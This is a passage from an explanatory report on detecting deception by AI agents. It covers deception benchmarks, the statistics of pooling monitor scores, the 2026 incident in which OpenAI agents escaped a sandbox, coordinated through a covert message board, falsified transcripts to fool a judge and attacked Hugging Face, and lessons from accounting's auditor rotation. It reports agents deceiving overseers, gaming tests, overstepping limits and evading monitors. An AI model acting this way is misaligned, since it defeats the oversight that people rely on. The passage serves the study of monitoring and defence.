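| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | −0.90 |

Models that deceived more tended to earn less trust, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 averages. The correlation is partly built into the design, because Xu and colleagues told the supervisor to lower its trust when it noticed deception, and the auditor could read the supervisor's complaints.

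Two models were exceptions. The auditor flagged o3 about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, yet the supervisor trusted o3 more. The auditor also flagged gpt-oss-120b in three-quarters of rounds, but the supervisor's average satisfaction with that model was 0.31, above the pass mark of 0.2. The supervisor had instructions to score work below the pass mark if it found severe deception, so either the supervisor missed a lot of deception or the auditor flagged too much. Xu and colleagues didn't test a supervisor without memory, so their results can't show whether memory made the supervisor better or worse at noticing deception.

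Xu and colleagues measured how pressure affected deception in two models. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 20.7% under low pressure to 35.6%, 38.0% and 47.8% as pressure increased to critical. GPT-4o's rate rose from 45.8% under low pressure to 64.7% under high pressure, then fell to 50.6% under critical pressure. The standard errors for GPT-4o were as large as 15 percentage points, so this pattern may be due to chance. They suggest that critical events made GPT-4o discuss the risks openly. For example, when a chief executive demanded the conclusion that the product was ten times better than its rivals, GPT-4o answered that claims should rest on evidence.

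Models that needed more rounds also deceived more (r = 0.72). A performer gets extra rounds only when the supervisor rejects its work, so weaker models may both need more attempts and make up more of what they can't produce. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models become less honest over a long project.

Deception rates also depended on the setting. When three of the models planned a student hackathon instead, they ranked in the same order but deceived more often. For example, o4-mini's rate was 55.7%.

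### How reliable is the auditor?

A human expert spent three hours checking the auditor's verdicts on one 16-round project and agreed with 15 of them. The auditor had excused a small arithmetic mistake and flagged a figure that the performer had inflated tenfold and defended with a false formula. They disagreed about a case where the performer cited a source for a measure and then proposed its own threshold. The auditor called this falsification because the threshold wasn't in the source, but the expert thought it was a harmless suggestion.

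Three people then labelled 155 rounds from ten projects. Their agreement with the auditor, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.732. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. If the people and the auditor each flagged half of the rounds, this value would mean that they agreed on about 87% of rounds and disagreed on about 21 of the 155. That is good enough to distinguish a model that deceives in 21% of rounds from one that deceives in 79%, but not to rank models a few points apart.

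It is harder to tell whether the performers meant to deceive. The auditor's instructions require a plausible intent to mislead, and Xu and colleagues argue that the events give the performers a motive. But an event that removes data also makes honest mistakes more likely. The instructions also list later fixes as possible signs that the performer already knew about a problem, so the auditor could count an honest correction against the performer.

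Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, were stricter about timing. They gave agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as email and shopping, and checked each report against what the agent had seen and done by that point. If a tool returned an error at turn 6, the auditor could assume the agent knew about it only from turn 7 onwards. Honestly reported failures didn't count as deception, and the auditor recorded whether the agent later corrected a misleading claim. Each of the 477 tasks with added pressure had a counterpart without it.

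In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. It had the highest deception rate of the nine models. In the runs where the auditor reached a clear verdict, it flagged GPT-6 Astra only a few times and never flagged Claude Opus 5. The high rates that Xu and colleagues found in models from 2024 and 2025 therefore don't apply to all current models, although the tasks and auditors differ too much for a direct comparison.

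The choice of auditor also matters. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a check in which other AI judges regraded the same stored conversations. The measured rates changed, sometimes by a lot when a judge agreed poorly with people, but the main comparisons held, including the finding that detection became less common as trust increased. This is another reason to rely more on the broad ranking of the 11 models than on the exact percentages, and to be wary of a judge that has come to trust an agent.

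### A repeated mistake in one project

One of the published transcripts shows what a judge can learn from earlier rounds. In round 8, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to design a business model using two files. Its checklist also cited the startup's financial data and a pricing plan, neither of which was one of those files. The supervisor told it to cite only the current files or give the number of the round in which an older file had appeared.

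Gemini opened its round 10 report by claiming it had "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability". It then cited the financial data without a round number again, and the supervisor objected again. In round 13, it described its messaging advice as grounded in the startup's positioning research, but several of its citations pointed to older files, again without round numbers. Xu and colleagues think Gemini began by making a mistake but ended up intentionally hiding the truth.

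A stateless judge reading round 13 could compare the citations with the list of current files and find the mismatch. It would probably treat this as a formatting mistake, because it wouldn't have the supervisor's two earlier complaints. It also couldn't tell whether the older files existed, so it might wrongly accuse Gemini of inventing them. The history makes the repeated mistake look worse but rules out that more serious charge. "Deception" is still a strong word here, because Gemini named the files openly and may have been bad at following the rule rather than trying to hide anything.

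A judge can catch some deception without the history. In another project, Qwen3-235B claimed that 33% of customer losses were related to links to other software, and cited a file that contained no such figure. Anyone who opened the file could have caught this without knowing about earlier rounds. Falsification was the most common type of deception in the study, which may help explain why an auditor that saw one step at a time found most of what the full-history auditor found.

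### Single steps compared with the whole record

Xu and colleagues compared these two auditors on four models:

| Model | Deception rate, single step | Deception rate, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The full-history auditor flagged 7.1 percentage points more on average than the single-step auditor. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The single-step auditor may also have judged only the steps that followed an event, in which case the two columns cover different rounds.

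Xu and colleagues take the higher rates as support for reading the whole history. But an auditor can flag more rounds either by finding more deception or by wrongly accusing honest performers more often, and no one checked whether the extra flags were right.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided this problem by using cases with known answers. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a customer-support desk without mistakes. A program then copied these runs and put one fault into each copy, for example by issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. Mohammadi scored judges by

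Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged.

A judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones on four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so Δ was zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the clean ones. A smaller model flagged 99% of faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run.

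Access to the record wasn't enough by itself. When the larger model could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69 on the faults that didn't change the reply, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. A company that gives its judge thirty old reports would also have to tell it what to look for.

Mohammadi compared the steps of a single episode with its final reply, so the test doesn't measure memory across episodes. A similar test of LH-Deception would plant deceptions in known rounds of otherwise honest projects, then give both auditors the original and altered projects. Xu and colleagues didn't do this, so it's unclear how much the history helped their auditor.

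### Why single looks miss slight shading

An agent shades a report when it makes the results look slightly better than they are, perhaps by leaving out one weak run. Suppose a stateless judge gives every report a suspicion score. Honest reports average 0 and shaded ones average 0.3. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation has nothing to do with honesty. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate how much a company loses by looking at each score separately.

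Suppose also that the company reads 100 reports and accepts a 0.135% chance of falsely accusing an honest agent at any point. This is the chance that a normal variable is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

If the company looks at each score separately, it needs a threshold t that an honest agent will almost never exceed in 100 attempts. Writing Φ(t) for the chance that one honest score is below t, the condition is

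1 − Φ(t)¹⁰⁰ = 0.00135,

which gives t ≈ 4.2. A shaded report has to exceed its own average by 3.9 standard deviations to reach this threshold. The chance of that is about 0.005% per report, so an agent that shades all 100 reports has only about a 0.5% chance of getting caught.

The company can instead add up the scores and divide by the square root of their number:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/√n.

If the errors are independent, S still has a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 for an honest agent and 0.3√n for one that always shades. With 100 reports, the shading agent's S averages 3, the alarm threshold, so the company catches it 50% of the time. With 400 reports, S averages 6 and the company catches the agent 99.9% of the time.

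The total works better because each shaded report adds 0.3 to it, while the random errors partly cancel out. Looking at each report separately doesn't work better with more reports, because the company then needs a stricter threshold, which almost exactly offsets the extra chances to catch the agent. With 400 reports, this method would still catch only about 0.5% of shading agents.

All of this is possible with a memoryless judge. The judge can score each report in a separate call, as long as the company keeps the scores and a simple program adds them up.

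The company should record the scores, though, not just the verdicts. Suppose the judge rejects only reports that score above 3. An honest agent would average about 0.14 rejections per 100 reports and a shading agent about 0.35, so in most cases neither will have any. A log of only approvals and rejections would lose most of the evidence.

After a year of weekly reports, the company would catch only 20% of shading agents using the total, and collecting 400 reports would take almost eight years. To speed this up, it could have the judge score individual experiments, if shading is visible in those too. At 20 experiments a week, it would have 400 scores in 20 weeks. It could also set a lower threshold if an alarm leads only to a closer human check. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would catch about 70% of shading agents after a year of weekly reports.

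A simple total also gives a long-serving agent too much credit. If an agent writes 300 honest reports and then shades 100, the total over all 400 catches it only about 7% of the time, compared with 50% for the last 100 alone. The company doesn't know in advance when the shading will start, but a method called CUSUM, from the 1950s, can deal with this. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations in which a user tries, over several turns, to get a model to break its safety rules. After each turn, the running total becomes

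Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where Λₜ is the latest risk score, converted to log-odds, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. An alarm goes off when G reaches a set level. Since G can't fall below zero, an agent can't build up a reserve of good behaviour to spend later. In the example of weekly reports, a standard choice would be to subtract 0.15 each time, halfway between the honest and shaded averages, so that the total of an honest agent tends to drift back to zero.

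### When the judge repeats its own mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge's errors are independent from one report to the next. But every call uses the same model, which may make the same error about the same agent each time. If the judge rates blunt writing as more suspicious, for example, an honest agent that writes bluntly will get a slightly high score every week, and adding more scores won't remove that error.

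Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two scores. Measured in standard deviations, the average gap between a shading agent's total and an honest agent's is then

0.3√n/√(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this rises toward a limit of 0.3/√ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the limit is 3, so even with an endless series of reports, the company wouldn't catch more than half of the shading agents at the same false-alarm rate. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.95 and the company would catch only about 2%.

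| Reports | Separate looks | Pooled, independent errors | Pooled, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.5% | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50% | 19% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 38% |

The last column is for a company that knows about the correlation and raises its threshold to allow for it. If the company instead treats the errors as independent, it will accuse too many honest agents. With 400 reports and ρ = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm would be about 9% instead of 0.135%.

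A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in a handful of reports, and actual judges may be much worse. The faults in Mohammadi's study included four invented promises that a program had added to the agent's replies. The judge that checked every step always caught one of them, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority vote over three samples from the same model did not measurably help.

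Different models can also share gaps in their knowledge. EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part in a 2026 contest to detect lies by AI models, compared the knowledge of a judge and the model it was judging on a set of trivia questions. When one lacked the knowledge to answer a question, the other lacked it too about 96% of the time, although each lacked it for only about 23% of the questions overall. Switching between judges may therefore reduce ρ without bringing it close to zero.

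The company can correct some shared errors by having people thoroughly check a sample of the agent's reports. If the honest reports in that sample score 0.2 on average instead of 0, the company can subtract 0.2 from future scores. But this correction is uncertain, because the average of 25 checked reports has a standard error of 0.2, two-thirds of the effect the company is trying to detect.

### Contradictions between reports

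Adding up scores works only if each shaded report looks a little suspicious by itself. Suppose the research agent writes in report 1 that it has collected 5,000 problems and will keep 500 of them for testing only. In report 9, it writes that it has trained a model on all 5,000, and it gives an excellent test result. That result may be worthless, because the model has already seen the test problems, but a judge has to read both reports to find the contradiction. Training on 5,000 problems is normal, so a judge that reads only report 9 has no reason to be suspicious. The average suspicion score is then 0 instead of 0.3, and the sum also averages 0, whether the company has 9 reports or 900.

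*Magnet* makes a similar argument about people who spread a harmful project over many sessions. A login page and code for sending emails each look harmless, but together they could be parts of a scam. A single harm score for each user dilutes such evidence with ordinary activity and discards the details before anyone knows which of them will matter.

The reader that compares reports doesn't need lasting memory. The company can give reports 1 and 9 to a fresh call, ask whether they conflict, and clear the context. It can leave out the old verdicts and any remarks about the agent, which would avoid much of the anchoring and favouritism found in earlier experiments. As with Ought's workers, the difficulty is choosing what to compare. One method is to have a stateless call copy certain facts, such as the size of the test set, from each report into a table and let a program look for changes, but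 this works only for facts that someone thought to include.

Researchers have used contradictions to find errors they couldn't identify directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could test a model that was better than they were at a task. People may not know the right answer, but they can notice when two answers can't both be right. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of effectively identical positions. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records sometimes reversed direction over time, though records can only improve. In a legal test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

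The company could use similar checks on its research agent. It could ask the agent, in separate fresh contexts, how many problems it had kept for testing and how many it had used for training. The company could then check whether the answers were consistent without knowing the true numbers. A more recent paper, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026), uses inconsistency to measure deception itself. It compared what 16 models appeared to believe with what they said, and found that for most of them the mismatch grew as tasks became harder. It also found that more capable models weren't always more honest.

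A contradiction doesn't prove deception, because the agent may have collected another 500 test problems between reports 1 and 9, or made a mistake. LH-Deception therefore instructs its auditor to look for facts that change without an explanation. That rule may still be too strict for a research project, where people often revise their conclusions and don't explain every change. The company could ask the agent to explain a contradiction and then check the explanation against the logs.

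Consistency checks also miss a lie that the agent repeats in every report. If it always says that it kept the test problems separate, its reports will agree with each other, and a judge can discover that the claim is false only from the training logs. Omissions are even harder to catch because there may be no false statement to check. EleutherAI warns that deception in long projects may consist entirely of omissions and distorted emphasis, which are difficult to label and detect. If the agent runs an experiment eight times and reports only the two successes, a judge could read every report and find no contradiction. To catch the omission, the judge would have to compare the reports with a record of every run that the agent can't edit.

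## OpenAI's long-horizon agents in 2026: reading sequences of actions

The performers in LH-Deception advised an imaginary startup. By 2026, OpenAI had models that worked on real tasks for hours or days, and some of them misbehaved in ways that its checks on single actions missed. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads a whole session. But in July 2026, hundreds of its agents worked together to attack the AI hosting company Hugging Face, passing information between sessions through a service that nobody had intended as a memory.

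### Monitoring a whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

In one test, the model had to improve a method for training a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. A later entry from Anthropic's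 Claude Opus 4.7 used the model's discovery and credited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then got past it in several steps. OpenAI uses this case to argue that each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. But the model openly explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, which weakens the example. A monitor that read one of those comments might not have needed to see the rest of the session.

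OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made several changes before restoring limited access. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this in long sessions. The new monitor follows the trajectory as it grows and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

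Reading sequences of actions gives the monitor memory within an episode, which may last several days. OpenAI describes no memory that persists between sessions, so the monitor may still be unable to punish or reward an agent for its behaviour in an earlier session.

All the evidence that the monitor works comes from OpenAI, which gives no catch rate. OpenAI reran a "small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in these reruns, which makes the comparison less exact. OpenAI didn't report how the new monitor compared with an equally capable one that saw only single actions, or how often the new monitor interrupted harmless work. It says only that the first version was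 deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

Describing the misses as low-severity is also debatable. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. Little harm resulted, but a monitor that can pause a session should ideally catch such a command before it can take effect.

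### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 20, the day OpenAI published this account, its staff found evidence that its agents had carried out an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

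Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages.

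Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task used the shared service to leave a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of them were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

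Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive an AI judge that OpenAI hadn't set up. They believed the judge would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They could have passed by submitting flags they had already worked out.

An agent that expects a judge to read its whole record has a reason to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The entries all looked like small experiments, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs.

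### What investigators could see only across agents

Some of the conduct made sense only when investigators compared several agents. Agents near the end of their budgets sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. A table of test results would have listed such an agent as having failed or crashed, while the benefit appeared in other agents' work.

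The group's organisation was also hard to see from one transcript. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Another agent read four files from a public dataset, which is ordinary behaviour by itself, but other agents had put the files there after taking the contents from Hugging Face's compromised machines.

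The investigation shows how much investigators can miss when they have only part of the record. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, though a later search by OpenAI found six. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On their third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, identified a likely author for 99 of 100 sampled messages, and could work out how the large projects had developed.

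The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that people sometimes missed for a while. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less concerning because the other agents on the message board had approved it. A fresh context doesn't protect a judge from this leniency, because the influence comes from the record under review. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

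People can also split up an attack on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. They gave Claude technical tasks that each looked routine, and told it that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. This is in some ways a better example than the Hugging Face attack of the need to compare episodes, because Claude's reasoning about a single task might contain no sign of the real purpose.

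### One alarm could have been enough

Many of the agents at OpenAI revealed what they were doing, often writing in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before going ahead. A stateless monitor that read single transcripts could have noticed this. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that in preliminary tests, another system, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI made both claims after it knew the details of the attack.

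A larger group of misbehaving agents makes a first alarm more likely. If a stateless monitor has only a 1% chance of flagging each of 1,200 misbehaving agents, and its errors are independent, it has a more than 99.99% chance of flagging at least one. It is harder to recognise that an alarm matters. Suppose, in another invented example, that the monitor flags 10% of the 1,200 agents on the message board and 1% of 20,000 honest agents. It then raises 120 correct alarms and 200 false ones. Any single alarm is probably false, but someone who compares all 320 may notice that 120 of them involve the same message board.

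Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security tool flagged activity in the research environment. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service to exchange messages, and advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the service failed under heavy use, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

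These were failures of monitoring in general. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, so most research runs lacked a comparable check, with or without memory. In June, the people on call knew that agents in separate runs were communicating, but judged that they didn't need to act. A better memory might have helped the July responders connect their findings with those from May and June, but only if someone had recorded the earlier findings as important. Nobody has measured what memory adds by giving the same transcripts to a stateless monitor and to one that remembers earlier runs.

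OpenAI now plans to set rules for when staff must escalate a problem, including any unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. To detect coordination between runs, some part of the system has to compare them, whether by adding up suspicion scores or by summarising many interactions, as Anthropic does.

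### Shared storage as hidden memory

The message board grew out of notes in shared services. OpenAI found that agents had written these notes during training, often as external memory for themselves or to test how a service worked. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they weren't alone. On May 12, for example, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a message asking others to upload it, and agents began to find notes of this kind the next day.

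By July, agents were using the storage to make up for memory lost within a run. Their computing environments occasionally reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found its own messages but didn't remember sending them. Some agents backed up their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset.

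Agents also passed their work on to successors. The agent that started the July message board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer soon became the coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments. This resembles Ought's relay experiment, in which each programmer continued from the previous one's notes, but the developer had intended every agent to start from nothing.

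On July 6, OpenAI replaced the shared service with a new copy, which erased the earlier messages, but agents were exchanging messages there again two days later. The model that drove the attack had trained while the earlier board existed, and its tendency to write such messages remained in its weights after the old ones were erased. OpenAI thinks that training had rewarded improvised communication and probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board.

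On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. The stored material meant they could continue from the earlier agents' work without any memory of it.

### Judges that can read or write shared files

The same thing could happen to a judge whose context the company clears every Friday. If the judge can open a shared drive, anything left there during earlier episodes can act as cross-episode memory.

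The effect depends on who can write to the drive:

- If the judge can write there and read its notes later, it can remember old disputes and favours even though its context starts empty.
- If the research agent can write there and the judge can read it, the evaluated system controls the judge's memory. It could leave a note saying that earlier judges had already checked its method.
- If the judge can write there but never read it, the drive is only an external record.

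Several judges with access to the same drive could also influence each other. One might leave a note that a certain kind of mistake is acceptable, and the others might adopt that standard. The company would then have fewer independent opinions than it thought. If the agent could also write to the drive, it and the judges could collude without sharing a conversation.

A judge probably has less reason than the OpenAI agents to look for such a channel. Many of those agents had impossible tasks and enough budget to run for days, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A judge that reads one report and returns a verdict within a minute has little opportunity to do the same. The risk is greater for a judge that searches files, runs code and can keep working until it reaches a conclusion. Those abilities also make a judge better at checking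 evidence, so a company may not want to give them up.

The company can instead give each judge a temporary workspace with a copy of the report and the relevant logs, and delete the workspace after the verdict. A separate program can copy the verdict to a log that neither the judge nor the agent can open. The company can test this separation by having one judge save a harmless code word and checking whether a later judge can find it. The test has to include every service the judge can reach. The OpenAI agents left their messages in a service for downloading software, and a check of ordinary shared folders would have missed them.

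## Auditor rotation: how accounting has traded familiarity against a fresh look

Accountants have had to choose between fresh judges and experienced ones for much longer than AI developers have. An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors and others who can't check them themselves. After many years with the same client, an auditor may like or trust its managers too much to question them properly, which regulators call the familiarity threat. A new auditor doesn't have that problem, but also doesn't know which parts of the business have produced errors or what the managers promised to fix last year.

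The usual compromise is rotation, a limit on how long an auditor may serve a client. Partner rotation replaces the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit and signs the report, with another from the same firm, which keeps its files and most of its team. Firm rotation replaces the whole firm. This loses more knowledge, but the new auditors have less reason to protect their predecessors, who work for another firm.

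### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits the tenure of auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidelines from the EU's audit regulators, quotes the regulation's aim of addressing the familiarity threat and making auditors more independent.

Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* says a firm may audit the same client for at most ten years, though member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the client invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A firm that reaches the limit must wait four years before auditing that client again. The partners in charge must change at least every seven years and wait three years before returning to the client's audit. These rules have applied since June 2016 and were still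 in force in June 2026, in a version consolidated in January 2024.

European law requires auditor rotation, but under Better Regulation's *Article 18 Hand-over file*, the outgoing firm must give its successor access to the detailed reports it wrote for the client's audit committee in previous years, and to what it told the authorities. The new firm can therefore see the old firm's conclusions. The experiments in which random old scores lowered AI judges' grades are a reason to be careful about giving a new AI judge its predecessor's conclusions.

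The United States requires partner rotation but has never required firm rotation. In August 2011, the PCAOB (2011), which regulates the auditors of public companies, asked for comments on whether to require firm rotation. Its chairman, Doty (2011), argued in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* that the board had to address the largest audit firms' long association with their major clients. He saw rotation as a way to offset the basic conflict of interest created by clients paying their auditors. Another board member, Hanson (2011), agreed in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* that it was a good time to review auditors' independence but urged caution. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) pointed out that any rule would also need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB dropped the proposal in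 2014, before it reached the SEC for approval.

Doty's argument was partly about money, and rotation affects money and familiarity differently. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from a client and has to leave after ten years. If it annoys the client in year 2 and loses the contract, it gives up $8 million in future profit. In year 10 it has no future profit to lose, but it knows the managers very well and may be too friendly with them. Its successor doesn't know them at all, but may be too eager to keep the job because it has nine more years of profit to protect.

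In the simplest case, a stateless AI judge avoids both problems because it remembers no past relationships and earns no fees. Something like the second problem can still arise if the people who choose the judge would prefer a lenient one.

### Why long relationships make collusion easier

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model that explains why an organisation might want to keep supervisors from getting to know the people they supervise. In the model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor reports to the principal on the agent's circumstances. The agent knows whether a job is easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof. If the job is easy, the agent wants the supervisor to hide the proof, because the principal would otherwise expect more work for the same pay. The agent can offer the supervisor a favour for doing so.

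In a simplified version, hiding the proof is worth g to the agent, and a share λ of that value can reach the supervisor as a favour. The principal has to pay the supervisor at least

λg

for handing over the proof, or the supervisor does better by hiding it. A court won't enforce a secret bargain, so λ depends on how far the two trust each other to keep it. With g = 10, the principal might have to pay 3 to keep a stranger honest (λ = 0.3) but 9 to keep an old associate honest (λ = 0.9). The same trust allows an AI judge and a research agent to exchange favours when both expect to meet again.

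Tirole concluded that long-run relationships may be undesirable for this reason, and that organisations will tend to run on impersonal rules. A memoryless judge with a fixed marking scheme follows a very impersonal rule. But Tirole's model explains only favours given in exchange for something. The critics in the peer-preservation experiment favoured a trusted peer even though nobody had offered them anything, so a company can't rule out favouritism by checking that its judge has nothing to gain.

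In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks, finds something and misreports it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bargain in which the supervisor agrees in advance not to look. An inspector can tell from a log of an AI judge's actions if it never opened the files for an experiment it was supposed to rerun. To find out whether it opened them and ignored a problem, the inspector has to reread the evidence. The paper finds that the principal can ignore the agreement not to look when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information, a condition that is easier to meet with an AI judge than with an accountant.

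### Partner rotation in China

China has been a useful place to study partner rotation because, since 2004, it has required listed companies to replace the partners who sign their audit reports after five years. The rule sets the date of the change, whereas voluntary changes often follow a dispute, so researchers can learn little from them about the effect of a fresh look.

*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed companies between 2004 and 2011 and found that audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory change of audit partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and there was none where legal institutions were more developed. One explanation is that a new partner helps most when auditors face few other consequences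 for poor work. If the same holds for AI, clearing a judge's memory would matter less in a company that already rechecks the judge's verdicts.

These results are hard to interpret because researchers seldom know whether a company's accounts were right. Many look instead at accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet been received as cash, because accruals depend on estimates that managers can manipulate. A new partner who changes the estimates may have corrected them or may just be more cautious. Studies of partner rotation in other countries have had mixed results.

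A rotation rule also has to keep the old partner away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examines China, where the old partner may return after two years. Returns were more common when the client had just had to make larger corrections to its accounts under the replacement. Partners who returned also tended to treat the client more favourably, so two years apart didn't seem to end the relationship. These clients may have wanted their lenient partner back, though difficult accounts are also a good reason to bring back someone who knows them.

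CUHK Business School raises a related concern, that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors may make rotation in China less effective. A new partner can ask the old one why they accepted an odd valuation, and may get an explanation that nobody wrote down. But the old partner can also pass on misplaced confidence in a finance director, and others can't inspect that conversation the way they could a handover file.

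### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from pollution audits, where researchers can check auditors' reports by measuring the pollution themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state had required yearly audits of its most polluting industrial plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and send the results to the regulator.

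Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably skipping some of the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

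- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
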